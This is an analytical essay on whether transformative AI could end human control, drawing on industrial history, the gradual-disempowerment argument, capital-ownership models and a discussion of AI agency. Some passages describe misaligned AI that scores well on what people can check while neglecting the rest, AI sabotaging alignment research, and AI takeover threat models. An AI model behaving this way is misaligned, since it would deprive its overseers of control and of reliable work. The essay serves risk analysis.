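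Industrialisation widened the gap in military power between peoples. Muehlhauser observes that a society with greater war-making capacity demonstrates it by winning wars, and gives the waves of colonisation as the example. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and artillery killed about ten thousand men in a morning and lost about fifty. Although humanity's war-making capacity had never been higher, the Sudanese were unable to decide or correct the course of their own society for the next half-century. Spain had conquered Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century, long before the steam engine, with steel, horses, local allies and the diseases its soldiers carried. Steamships, railways and modern guns made conquest easier and extended it to places Europeans had previously been unable to hold, such as the interior of Africa.

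The new factories also strengthened slavery for a time. To supply British mills, American planters grew cotton with slave labour, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. These workers had no say in the industrial economy, though few workers anywhere were more important to it.

Within Britain, the people who lost most were often those whose skills machines replaced. Machines reached spinning before weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, 2,000 hours with the machine of 1780, and 300 hours by about 1795. Cheap, plentiful yarn raised demand for weavers, who still worked by hand at home, and many displaced spinners took up weaving. The years from about 1780 to 1800 were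 a golden age for handloom weavers, but Allen (2018) argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that their high earnings helped to end it by making even a fairly inefficient weaving machine worth developing.

Handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Factories eventually displaced several hundred thousand of them and hired a smaller number of power-loom workers, who earned less and did more dangerous work. The weavers had almost no lawful way to resist. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for political reform. The weavers' grievances were prominent at the meeting, which the authorities broke up by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

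These events may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work to take this back, and wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labor".

Historians disagree about how typical the weavers' experience was. Koppl (2024), in *On Democracy and Capitalism*, argues that workers benefited from the Industrial Revolution immediately. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge a long debate over wages in the economy as a whole, but regard the collapse of weavers' wages as beyond dispute. For the question of control, wages matter less than the weavers' inability to stop the change, slow it or bargain over its terms. Those who went into the mills also gave up control of their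 working hours. The control the weavers lost went to other people, mainly mill owners and a Parliament of landowners.

### The horse

Displaced weavers could at least look for other work, and their children could learn other trades. People who fear that AI will replace human labour altogether often compare workers to horses instead.

Engines competed with horses from the start. James Watt popularised the term "horsepower" to sell steam engines to mill and mine owners, who already knew what a team of horses could do (DeLong, 2026, *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*). Yet the number of horses kept growing long after Watt. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses still had to haul them to and from the station, and steam engines were heavy and expensive for ordinary field work. In 1910, American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules, which supplied most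 of the farms' power (*Economic History of Tractors in the United States*).

The number of horses and mules on US farms reached almost 26 million in 1920. By 1958 it had fallen about 87 percent, to less than 3.4 million, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. The decline sped up, from 44 percent in the two decades to 1940 to 46 percent in the next decade and 57 percent in the eight years after that.

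Farmers replaced horses and mules with tractors partly because a tractor did more work in a day. A 1943 study in the South found that using one instead of mules also cut operating expenses by up to half for some tasks. Horses also had to be fed whether or not they worked. *Reshaping the Landscape* estimates that draft animals on American farms consumed the output of about 22 percent of all harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920, so a farmer who gave up a team could sell crops that the animals would have eaten. In 1956, most farmers who still used horses or mules worked them for fewer than ten days in the year. Nearly half of the animals that left farms that year were slaughtered, mostly for dog and cat food.

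The history of horses shows that a long record of working well alongside machines doesn't guarantee that this will continue. Demand for horses grew throughout well over a century of steam power, but the growth depended on there being jobs that engines did badly. Someone in 1910 could reasonably have concluded from that growth that engines and horses needed each other, but would have been wrong within a generation, as tractors took over most of those jobs on farms.

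People might be more like coal than like horses. More efficient steam engines used less coal for each task, but they made steam worth using for so many new tasks that total demand for coal rose sharply. AI could likewise make an hour of human work more productive and so increase demand for it. DeLong rejects the choice between the two comparisons, writing that "People can be horses and coal and a thousand other things", since AI will affect different workers differently. He points out that the most common job in the San Francisco Bay Area is home health aide. This variety is a good reason not to predict one fate for all workers, although a machine that could do every job would remove much of it.

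Even a complete collapse in demand for human labour would not put people in the position of horses. Horses owned nothing, and their owners kept what their work earned, so they had nothing to live on once that work was no longer worth the feed. Many people own houses, pensions or shares, and those who held shares in tractor companies profited as tractors replaced horses. People can also vote, and those who do no paid work can still have a great deal of influence. Few elected governments, for example, are willing to offend pensioners.

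Most importantly, horses never ran the system that employed them. People designed the tractors, decided whether to buy them and chose how many foals to breed. The horse population collapsed because farmers made millions of separate decisions about which animals were worth feeding. Horses had no control to lose, so their history is evidence about what happens to a creature that survives only by being useful to others. For humans to end up like horses, something other than humans would have to make the kind of decisions about us that farmers made about horses.

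The comparison with horses is closer for some people than for others. A family without savings in a country without elections lacks two protections that horses also lacked, and slave owners in the American South legally held people as property. Being human therefore doesn't guarantee ownership or a vote. People have these things because institutions uphold them, and what happened to horses doesn't show whether institutions would continue to do so if nobody needed human work.

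### Industrial labour and the vote

The crowd at Peterloo wanted representation in Parliament. Most British men had the vote by the end of 1884 and nearly all of them by 1918, when many women gained it too. Many historians and economists think industrialization helped bring this about. If they are right, the same process that ruined the weavers helped give later workers a share of control.

According to this argument, peasants find it hard to act together because they are scattered across the countryside, whereas factories bring workers into towns, where they can organise. When factory workers strike, production stops. Soldiers can disperse a crowd, but they cannot easily run a cotton mill, so repression costs the owners money. Past a certain point, those in power lose less by sharing power than by repressing the workers.

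*Industrialization and Democracy* (2021) tests this idea using data on manufacturing employment in 145 countries between 1845 and 2015. All the highly developed countries of the West and East Asia became democratic when about a quarter of their workers were in manufacturing, and almost no other country has reached that level without eventually becoming a well-functioning democracy. The correlation between manufacturing employment and democracy holds after allowing for income, inequality, fixed differences between countries and worldwide changes over time.

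A study of protest movements supports the same explanation. *Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) recorded which social groups dominated mass opposition movements around the world between 1900 and 2006. It found a very robust link between industrial workers' campaigns and democracy, but mixed evidence for middle-class campaigns. Their summary for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that industrial workers' movements did better at bringing about democracy than those of any other group, including rural labourers and religious and ethnic groups. Lacroix (2018) studied the plebiscites that Napoleon III held in France between 1852 and 1870, and found less support for his autocratic rule where more people worked in industry. Doubling industrial employment in a typical district would have reduced that support by roughly 2.5 to 5 points.

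Rulers had other reasons to want ordinary people's cooperation, several of which Von Knebel reviews. Governments needed huge numbers of willing soldiers, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. Industrialists needed workers who could read, which made them less hostile to the public schools that voters wanted. Factory owners also had less to fear than landowners from voters who might tax them, because they could threaten to move their capital abroad and landowners could not move their land.

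However, some early transitions to democracy fit the argument about workers badly. Collier and Mahoney (1995), in *Labor and Democratization*, concluded that working-class pressure often had little to do with the early transitions in Europe and Latin America. Switzerland became a democracy in 1848, when it had no industrial labour organisations. Canada, Australia and New Zealand generally had democratic government before they had much of an industrial workforce. In Italy, the prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, extended the vote while seeking support for a war in Libya. Conservatives elsewhere sometimes favoured extending the vote because they expected to control how poor people in their districts voted. But Collier and Mahoney credit workers with a crucial part in many of the transitions after 1974, including those in Spain and several South American countries. Earlier writers had explained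 these transitions mainly by bargaining among elites.

Workers and employers have not always wanted democracy either. *Contingent Democrats* (2000) argues that their support depends on circumstances, such as how much they rely on the state and how much they fear the poor, especially in countries that industrialised late. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023), Boix notes that at the height of the first Industrial Revolution both left and right believed that democracy and capitalism were incompatible. Koppl suggests that Britain's largest gains in political liberty followed a rise in workers' wealth, so prosperity may explain some of the gains that others attribute to labour's bargaining power.

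Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main motive, although the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1832 reform reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The main evidence for this doubt is that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That counts against the idea that private guns restrain rulers, but it has little bearing on strikes, which need no guns.

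The Swiss and Italian cases are more damaging because they refute the claim that, as a general rule, organised workers won the first democracies. They are consistent with a looser claim, that rulers share power when they need something from ordinary people, whether work, taxes, military service or political support. Giolitti, for example, wanted support for a war. But this claim is much harder to test, because one can find something the rulers wanted behind almost any extension of the vote.

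Being needed was not enough to give workers power. Enslaved cotton workers in the American South were indispensable but powerless, because their owners could force them to work. Germany was among the most industrial countries when its democracy collapsed in 1933, and East Germany remained a dictatorship for forty years despite its large industrial workforce. The evidence best supports the more limited conclusion that industrial workers tended to gain influence where others needed their work and they could withhold it together.

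### Two cases and what they have in common

Counted generously, there have been two economic transformations of the relevant size, the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. People took up farming independently in several parts of the world, but these cases count as one transformation because they were the same kind of change. Humans remained in charge after both transformations, so a change of this size does not have to end human control. Anyone who argues that AI will end human control merely because its economic effects will be enormous has to explain why the earlier transformations did not.

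Two cases are a very small sample, though, even if both are fair tests. If each transformation had a 50 percent chance of ending human control, humans would still keep control through both one time in four. At 30 percent, they would do so about half the time. So keeping control both times doesn't show that the risk was acceptably low.

During the agricultural and industrial revolutions, only other humans could have taken control, because no plough, ox or power loom could govern anyone. Humans would have remained in charge however dangerous large transformations are when something besides humans could take over, so the fact that they did is no evidence about that danger. Muehlhauser makes a similar point about disasters. He found no harmful change of transformative size in recorded history, and concluded that we have little evidence about such changes, rather than that they are unlikely.

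In both cases, humans had the advantage that the new methods depended on them. People had to drive the plough, mind the loom and decide what to plant or make, and mill owners needed customers. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on advanced AI, describes the machines of the industrial age as multipliers of human labour, and adds that "A thousand times zero is zero". In the eighteenth century, machines cut the labour needed to spin each unit of cotton by more than 99 percent, but some was still needed, so a large enough rise in output could still create jobs. If spinning had needed no human labour, no increase in output would have created any.

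The essay warns that extending the industrial precedent to AI may be a serious error, because AI could replace workers instead of multiplying what they do. The warning is sound but incomplete, because industrial machines depended on people in several ways, and AI might remove some of these dependencies without removing the others. An AI system could run a factory while the factory's human owners still decided what to make and sold the products to human customers. AI could also make the decisions in a firm that still employed thousands of people. Each arrangement would keep only some of the dependencies that protected human control in the past.

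Both transformations depended on people, but both were also slow, and none of the new tools had aims of their own. With only two examples, nobody can tell from history alone which of these conditions mattered most. The case for dependence rests on how it worked. Rulers and owners who need people to grow food, fight and run machines cannot do without people altogether, however badly they treat them. That kept control in human hands, but it did not prevent thousands of years of kings, slavery and empire.

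The two transformations are a much less comforting precedent for how power might be distributed among humans. Both seem to have shifted power from large numbers of people to those who controlled the new means of production or war. Farming did this for millennia, if Karnofsky's guess is right. Industrialisation took power from colonised peoples and, for a time, from many of its own workers, although workers later gained a share of power that few peasants had ever had. If AI resembles these transformations, we should expect humans to stay in charge but worry a good deal about which humans.

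We cannot infer from the word "transformative" how closely AI will resemble the agricultural and industrial transformations. Where AI still needs people to operate it, direct it and buy what it makes, those transformations are a reasonable guide to its effect on human control. Neither produced an economy that needed people in none of these roles, so we cannot learn from them who would control such an economy.

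## Whether replacing human labour would be enough

Suppose that over several decades AI comes to do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people can, and that no AI system ever tries to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could still lose control of its future for good. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human wants fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
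2. People keep these institutions serving them in two ways. They steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they supply the work and thought without which the institutions could not run.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought instead, people lose influence of both kinds, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue these rewards more effectively than humans do.
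5. Drift in one institution makes it worse in others, because money buys political influence and political influence brings in money.
6. If all the institutions drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

Most of this argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them, as kings needed soldiers and mill owners needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. They call an institution aligned or misaligned depending on how well it satisfies human wants, so a bank or a ministry could become misaligned even if every AI system in it followed its instructions exactly.

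### How influence would slip away

Labour receives about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Together, these figures describe people who earn money by making things for one another. A woman can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and because someone pays her for her own work. If AI did all these jobs, including hers, she would need another source of income. Without one, coffee firms would have little reason to cater to her tastes.

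Firms would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas training a person takes years. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, and few such costs apply to AI. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that did not. Once students expect machines to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, which leaves fewer people able to take the work back.

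Governments would face similar pressures. They have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and their police and soldiers could always refuse an order. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would not need its citizens for any of this. Elections might continue, but *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that institutions could come to see human deliberation as a slow and expensive step and remove it, leaving people to vote without deciding much.

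Culture might change in a less obvious way. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out with its believers, which has roughly limited how harmful an ideology can become. That limit would disappear if AI systems could write, select and pass on ideas without human help. A minor example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce much the same character in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted partly because language models reproduce it easily.

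Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy for lost wages, only shifts the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for income, while the government would no longer need their taxes. Asking officials to protect people from manipulative AI content would likewise give those officials power over what people read. Companies that profit from AI could also spend their money on influencing lawmakers and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

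The resulting disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, like the bystanders in the earlier example, while most economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

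### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already have little need of their citizens' work because they get most of their income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their people. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less to bargain with. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could weaken the incentive to invest in people everywhere, much as oil has done in some of these countries.

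Oil states have turned out very differently. In Equatorial Guinea the same president has ruled since long before the oil boom of the 1990s, and much of the population remains poor. Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar are among the richest people in the world, but they cannot vote out their ruling families. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. It remains one and saves much of its oil revenue in a public fund. Countries that share power widely before AI replaces their workers may therefore have better prospects.

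Even the richest ruler of an oil state needs human guards and engineers, and foreign customers who earn their money by working. A government that ran on AI might need none of them, so its citizens could be in a weaker position than Kuwaitis are today. But in every oil state, other people hold the power that citizens lack. Oil states therefore show how most people might lose influence, but they provide no example of rulers losing it too.

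### Good wages without bargaining power

Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60 to 5 percent. Total wages fall from 60 to 50, and income from capital rises from 40 to 950. If everyone owned an equal share of the capital and earned the same wage, everyone's income would rise tenfold. If wages fell evenly, a worker who owned no capital would lose a sixth of their income. But a tax of just over 1 percent on capital income would replace all the lost wages, so whether anyone became poor would depend on who controlled taxation and what they wanted.

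Wages might not fall at all. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Firms eventually automate all the work that growth cannot do without, such as producing energy, though they may leave some of the rest, such as hospitality, to people. In the simplest case, where growth requires every kind of work, output becomes

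Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the available computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from each unit. Nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to replicate her work, so labour's share is H/(Q + H). It reaches 5 percent when computers do nineteen times as much as people, and it keeps falling towards zero as Q grows.

Even so, total wages in Restrepo's model never drop below their level before AI. Any group of workers could in principle move to a place without AI and produce what they used to, so employers in a competitive market cannot pay workers as a whole less than that. With output at 1,000, total wages would have to be at least 60, or 6 percent of output. They could fall to 50, as in the invented example, only if something besides computing power and skill were scarce. For instance, total wages could fall below their earlier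 level if workers in the place without AI needed land and energy that AI firms also wanted. Kulveit and colleagues fear competition for such resources. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited because AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy.

The guarantee covers the total, not each worker. If computing power is plentiful and further automation requires only better algorithms, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI masters the last task that only people with her skills could do. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that in a competitive economy, the effect of a falling labour share on wages depends on how much capital there is per worker. It estimates that further automation would now raise average wages. But inequality would grow because people own very unequal amounts of capital.

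Demand for human company might also keep labour's share high. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives an example in which people get 10(1 − e^−K) units of satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and 1 − e^−L from L units of goods provided by humans, such as live concerts. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction, but people who already have plenty of them place little value on getting more. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what people will pay for a little more of each good, labour's share of spending is about 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

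The essay concludes that this will probably not happen. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, and rival armies may never feel they have enough machines. Human entertainment also takes time, so someone with far better machine-made entertainment might skip an ordinary concert even if it were free.

Wages matter less to the question of control than what would happen if people stopped working. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in the automated economy "we would not be missed". Output in that economy is the sum of what computers and people produce, so a general strike would reduce it only by labour's share, which is 5 percent or less once computers produce nineteen times as much as people. Even well-paid workers would have lost the kind of leverage that helped industrial workers win the vote.

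No such economy exists yet. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) calls recent evidence mixed on whether AI's displacement of workers shows up in aggregate figures. It also cites work that attributes much of the measured rise in capital's share of income to housing and firms' mark-ups, so a fall in labour's share does not by itself show that machines are replacing people.

### Who would own the capital?

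If nearly all income goes to capital, influence will depend heavily on who owns it. Owners have so far needed workers, because extra tools are of little use without people to use them. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, explains that when the rich accumulated capital, they drove down its returns and raised wages, which limited the resulting inequality. Robots that can use the extra tools would remove that limit.

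Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little value from automation. Trammell suggests that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle around 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

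Inequality could keep growing beyond that point, because the rich tend to save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. Poor countries would also suffer, since they have been catching up by putting cheap labour to better use. Trammell thinks a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to contain the inequality. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

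However extreme, this inequality is among humans, who still own all the capital. For humanity as a whole to lose economic power, some of the capital must stop serving any human. Suppose 1 percent of the world's capital is no longer under effective human direction, perhaps because shareholders of the firms that use it can no longer understand or influence what those firms do. If this capital grows by 20 percent a year and the rest by 10 percent, it overtakes the rest after ln 99 / ln(1.2/1.1) years, or about 53.

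These figures are also invented, and the result depends mostly on the difference in growth rates. If the escaped capital grew by 11 percent, overtaking would take about 500 years, and at 10 percent it would never happen. The initial amount matters much less, since starting with a tenth as much adds only 27 years. The growth rates could differ even if both kinds of capital earned the same return. If both earned 20 percent, but people spent half of their returns while all returns on the escaped capital were reinvested, human-directed capital would grow by 10 percent and escaped capital by 20 percent. When the escaped capital overtook theirs, humans would direct about 150 times as much capital as at the start, so they would not be poor. Their disempowerment would be relative, at least until they had to compete with the escaped capital for the same land.

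Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model how resources might escape in this way. AI systems do work that scores well on every measure but does not serve human intentions, and people cannot afford to check all of it. The amount that leaks away is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the work that AI does, s is the share that people can verify, and τ measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely the systems follow human intentions. If τ is 0.95 and people verify 80 percent of the work, 1 percent leaks. If either τ or s is 1, nothing does. So in this model capital cannot escape unless AI is at least somewhat misaligned.

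### Would everyone lose control?

The most detailed reply to the hypothesis is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson accepts that human labour may lose its value but not that humans as a whole would lose economic power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition from other AI systems will push those wages down until they barely cover renting the computers the systems run on, leaving nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax more than half of it and give the money to people. In the example of escaped capital, taxing half the returns would cut its growth from 20 to 10 percent, and it would never overtake the rest.

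Davidson thinks competition doesn't change this, because owners can stay competitive without giving their property away. An owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. Humans would similarly keep control of culture, because people with money would decide which films, advice and companions to pay for. People harmed by AI content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

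Davidson agrees that governments and companies might neglect citizens they no longer needed, but notes that somebody would still run those governments and companies. If AI does what they want, the few dozen people who lead the strongest states and AI firms would have truthful AI advisers, far cleverer than any human, to warn them if they were about to lose power. These leaders would be few enough to negotiate, and dealing with one another repeatedly would make cooperation easier to sustain. Davidson therefore expects power to be concentrated among a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

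He adds that handing decisions to AI might even increase people's control over outcomes if the AI is aligned and makes fewer mistakes than they do. He also sees less need to prepare for gradual disempowerment than for a coup or a takeover, because people could watch it develop and use powerful AI to respond.

Kulveit, commenting on Davidson's reply, objected that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, when wages also depend on the law. Another defender answered that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good answer, and it shows how fragile most people's position could become, but not that everyone would lose power, because those who seized the savings would be better off. Davidson proposed a safeguard: the state could give everyone an endowment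 from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. The government would then not have to vote people an income every year, but it could still take the endowment away.

Formal ownership might also stop bringing real power. Kulveit's example was Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the King's name although the King no longer decides how to spend it. He expects AI systems in large institutions to serve the institution's interests rather than those of the person nominally in charge. One reader pointed out, however, that kings lost their powers through conflict rather than gradually. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. If monarchy is the model, human leaders would lose power because someone fought them for it, which sounds more like a takeover or a coup.

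The defenders had a better answer about culture. Buyers can control what sellers produce only if they already know what they want, and culture shapes what people want. Kulveit's example was that anonymous accounts in India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk believes, though he is more than ten million times as rich as their owners. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture. Ownership would give little protection if the owners set their systems to win attention by any means, as many human publishers already do.

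The remaining dispute is whether powerful people would cooperate. One defender imagined leaders accepting a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases. Once some leaders accept such deals, others may have to do the same to keep up. Leaders already ignore good advisers, and even those who want to cooperate may be unable to agree on how to divide the gains.

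Davidson tried to build the most convincing version of this. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete, and to keep up, people must use AI that gives them a little of what they want and spends more than 99 percent of its effort on its own ends. This AI does not seek power, but it is clearly misaligned. People adopt philosophies that excuse the arrangement, and companies stop selling AI that would tell them the truth. Rival countries cannot make binding agreements because none will let another's AI inspect its training data. Davidson found the scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such large changes unlikely.

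### Would people let it happen?

Even a slow loss of influence would hurt some people early, and they might fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios wrongly treat society as passive. These scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse, such as companies using their profits to weaken regulation, but hardly any that would slow the process down. Kulveit and colleagues even compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm.

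Industrialisation provoked resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to spoil training data, and the 2023 strike in which the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than handloom weavers could. Fear of what AI will do could lead people to halt or redirect its development before the predicted change arrives. Jedlička calls such a break in society's course a "social singularity".

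The forecast that everyone would drift in the same direction is hard to believe, because countries differ in their laws and in how much they protect workers. Some would probably restrict AI while others embraced it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and international coordination, but they expect countries that restrict AI to fall behind those that don't. They also think an automated police force could stop a revolt before it began.

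Resistance also has to come in time. The machine breakers lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct effect was often short-lived. The writers' strike put pressure on the studios because the studios still needed writers. Workers will have the most leverage while AI has replaced few of them, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. Voters' leverage depends less on having a job, because a retired miner's vote counts as much as a working miner's, provided elections still affect how the country is governed.

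*Memetic Capture* (2026) describes how resistance might never form. If AI gradually changes what people value, they may experience the change as their own new preferences and see nothing to resist. This could happen, but a change in preferences is not always a loss of control, since people's values have changed many times before without AI. They would have lost control only if they could no longer get something different after changing their minds again.

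Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. He allows that people could lose control permanently, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. His criticism lowers the probability of a smooth decline more than it lowers the probability of losing control, because a failed revolt could leave those in power more secure.

### How much misalignment the argument needs

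Most people could lose influence even if no AI system were misaligned in the ordinary sense. It would be enough that the owners of obedient machines no longer needed other people's work and that voters could not make the owners share. This is a real route to losing control, but it ends in rule by a few people. Replacing labour also does not by itself make that outcome certain or permanent. Norway's citizens, for example, kept their votes when oil made their government rich.

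For everyone to lose influence, something must also prevent the owners and rulers from using the machines for their own purposes. Misalignment would prevent this. The alternatives are that powerful people knowingly give up control for short-term gain, or that institutions follow goals that none of their leaders share or can change. Kulveit thinks such outcomes remain possible with AI that "does what the developer wants and approves", and he is right that this is a low standard. An AI system that maximises a company's profits may do just what its developer wants while harming everyone else. But somebody still wants the profits and could give it different instructions. The defenders need to explain why the people giving the instructions would not change them, even when they were about to lose their own power.

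The misalignment could be much milder than a takeover would require. The systems might do well on whatever people can check and neglect the rest, without ever resisting correction. The misalignment might also begin with the users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, counts cases where deferring to AI distorts people's view of reality or their values, though it does not treat deference as harmful in itself. If teams of such people and their AI systems outcompete everyone else, a growing share of important work could stop reflecting what humans value.

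Davidson doubts that a middling degree of misalignment would last. People could have millions of AIs research the problem at more than a hundred times human speed. If those AIs were fairly well aligned, they would make their successors better aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be a takeover. Either way, a slow decline lasting decades would be unlikely.

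One defender replied that a solution might exist and still go unused, because safer AI might perform worse and competing firms would not accept that. Catalini and colleagues give another reason for doubt with a model in which alignment needs constant upkeep and decays as AI does more work that people cannot check. Using AI to check AI may only hide the problem, because similar systems tend to miss the same mistakes. These replies make a lasting middle state plausible but do not show that it is likely, and in both the AI is misaligned.

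Replacing human labour would make any misalignment more dangerous, though. Even very bad governments have seldom killed a large fraction of their citizens, and another participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that this is partly because those governments needed their citizens. While an economy needs people to run, whoever controls it has a reason to keep them alive, even if the controller is a misaligned AI.

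## Whether transformative AI must act as an agent

A misaligned AI system could take over an economy only if it were an agent, meaning that it pursued a goal for months or years, worked out its own way of reaching it, and had the means to act. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow human-level AI, observes that discussions of such AI often assume it will be an agent, although in theory a system could have the abilities without the agency. If transformative AI mostly answered questions, people would still face many dangers, including from one another, but an AI takeover would not be one of the main ones.

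### Degrees of agency

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, are willing to call even a sponge larva an agent of a humble sort, because it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, which a system can have in different amounts. Four features matter most to whether an AI system could take control:

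- Length of task: how long the system works before a person next instructs it or looks at what it has done.
- Freedom over means: how much of the method it chooses for itself.
- Persistence of goals: whether it goes on pursuing a goal after the task is over. A goal is the system's own, in the sense that matters here, if the system would keep pursuing it after the people in charge had withdrawn it.
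- Ability to act: what it can change in the world, whether through money, machines, software or people.

| System | Length of task | Freedom over means | Persistence of goals | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation service | Seconds | Choice of words | None | Produces a text |
| Driverless taxi | One trip | Route and manoeuvres | Until the passenger gets out | One vehicle |
| AI that proposes experiments | One query | Which experiment to suggest | None | Only through people who accept its proposals |
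| AI that runs a firm | Years | Nearly everything | As long as the owners' instructions stand, or longer | Money, contracts and staff |

Intelligence is not among the four, since a system can be highly intelligent without acting. However, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) counts it as one of three "pillars" of agency, along with goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. A system has a goal, in the paper's sense, if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning. A program that learns only to estimate probabilities has none, but it would acquire a preference if its developers made it give one kind of answer twice the weight of another.

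Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the danger they fear, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. This is plausible for takeovers by AI. A system whose goals end with the task gains nothing from power it could use only afterwards, and a system that can act only through a human reader needs that reader's help. Restricting a system to the internet would be a much weaker safeguard, because even the head of a large organisation could now do the whole job online. Removing agency would also do little to stop a small group from using obedient AI to rule everyone else.

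The definition of transformative AI does not require any of this agency. Karnofsky's wage criterion comes closest to requiring it, since much paid work takes months and involves many choices. An AI system that replaced a building-site manager would have to order materials, cope with late deliveries and decide what to do when it rained, so it would need three of the four features to a considerable degree. But site managers put up the building that the client wants and then move on to another. Employers want them to persist on a job, but to stop if the client cancels it.

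### A laboratory and a firm

AI could transform science while people chose and ran every experiment. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which the AI generates theories that could explain the data so far and gives each a probability. It then proposes experiments, favouring those whose results would best distinguish between the theories. People carry them out, add the results to the data, and start again.

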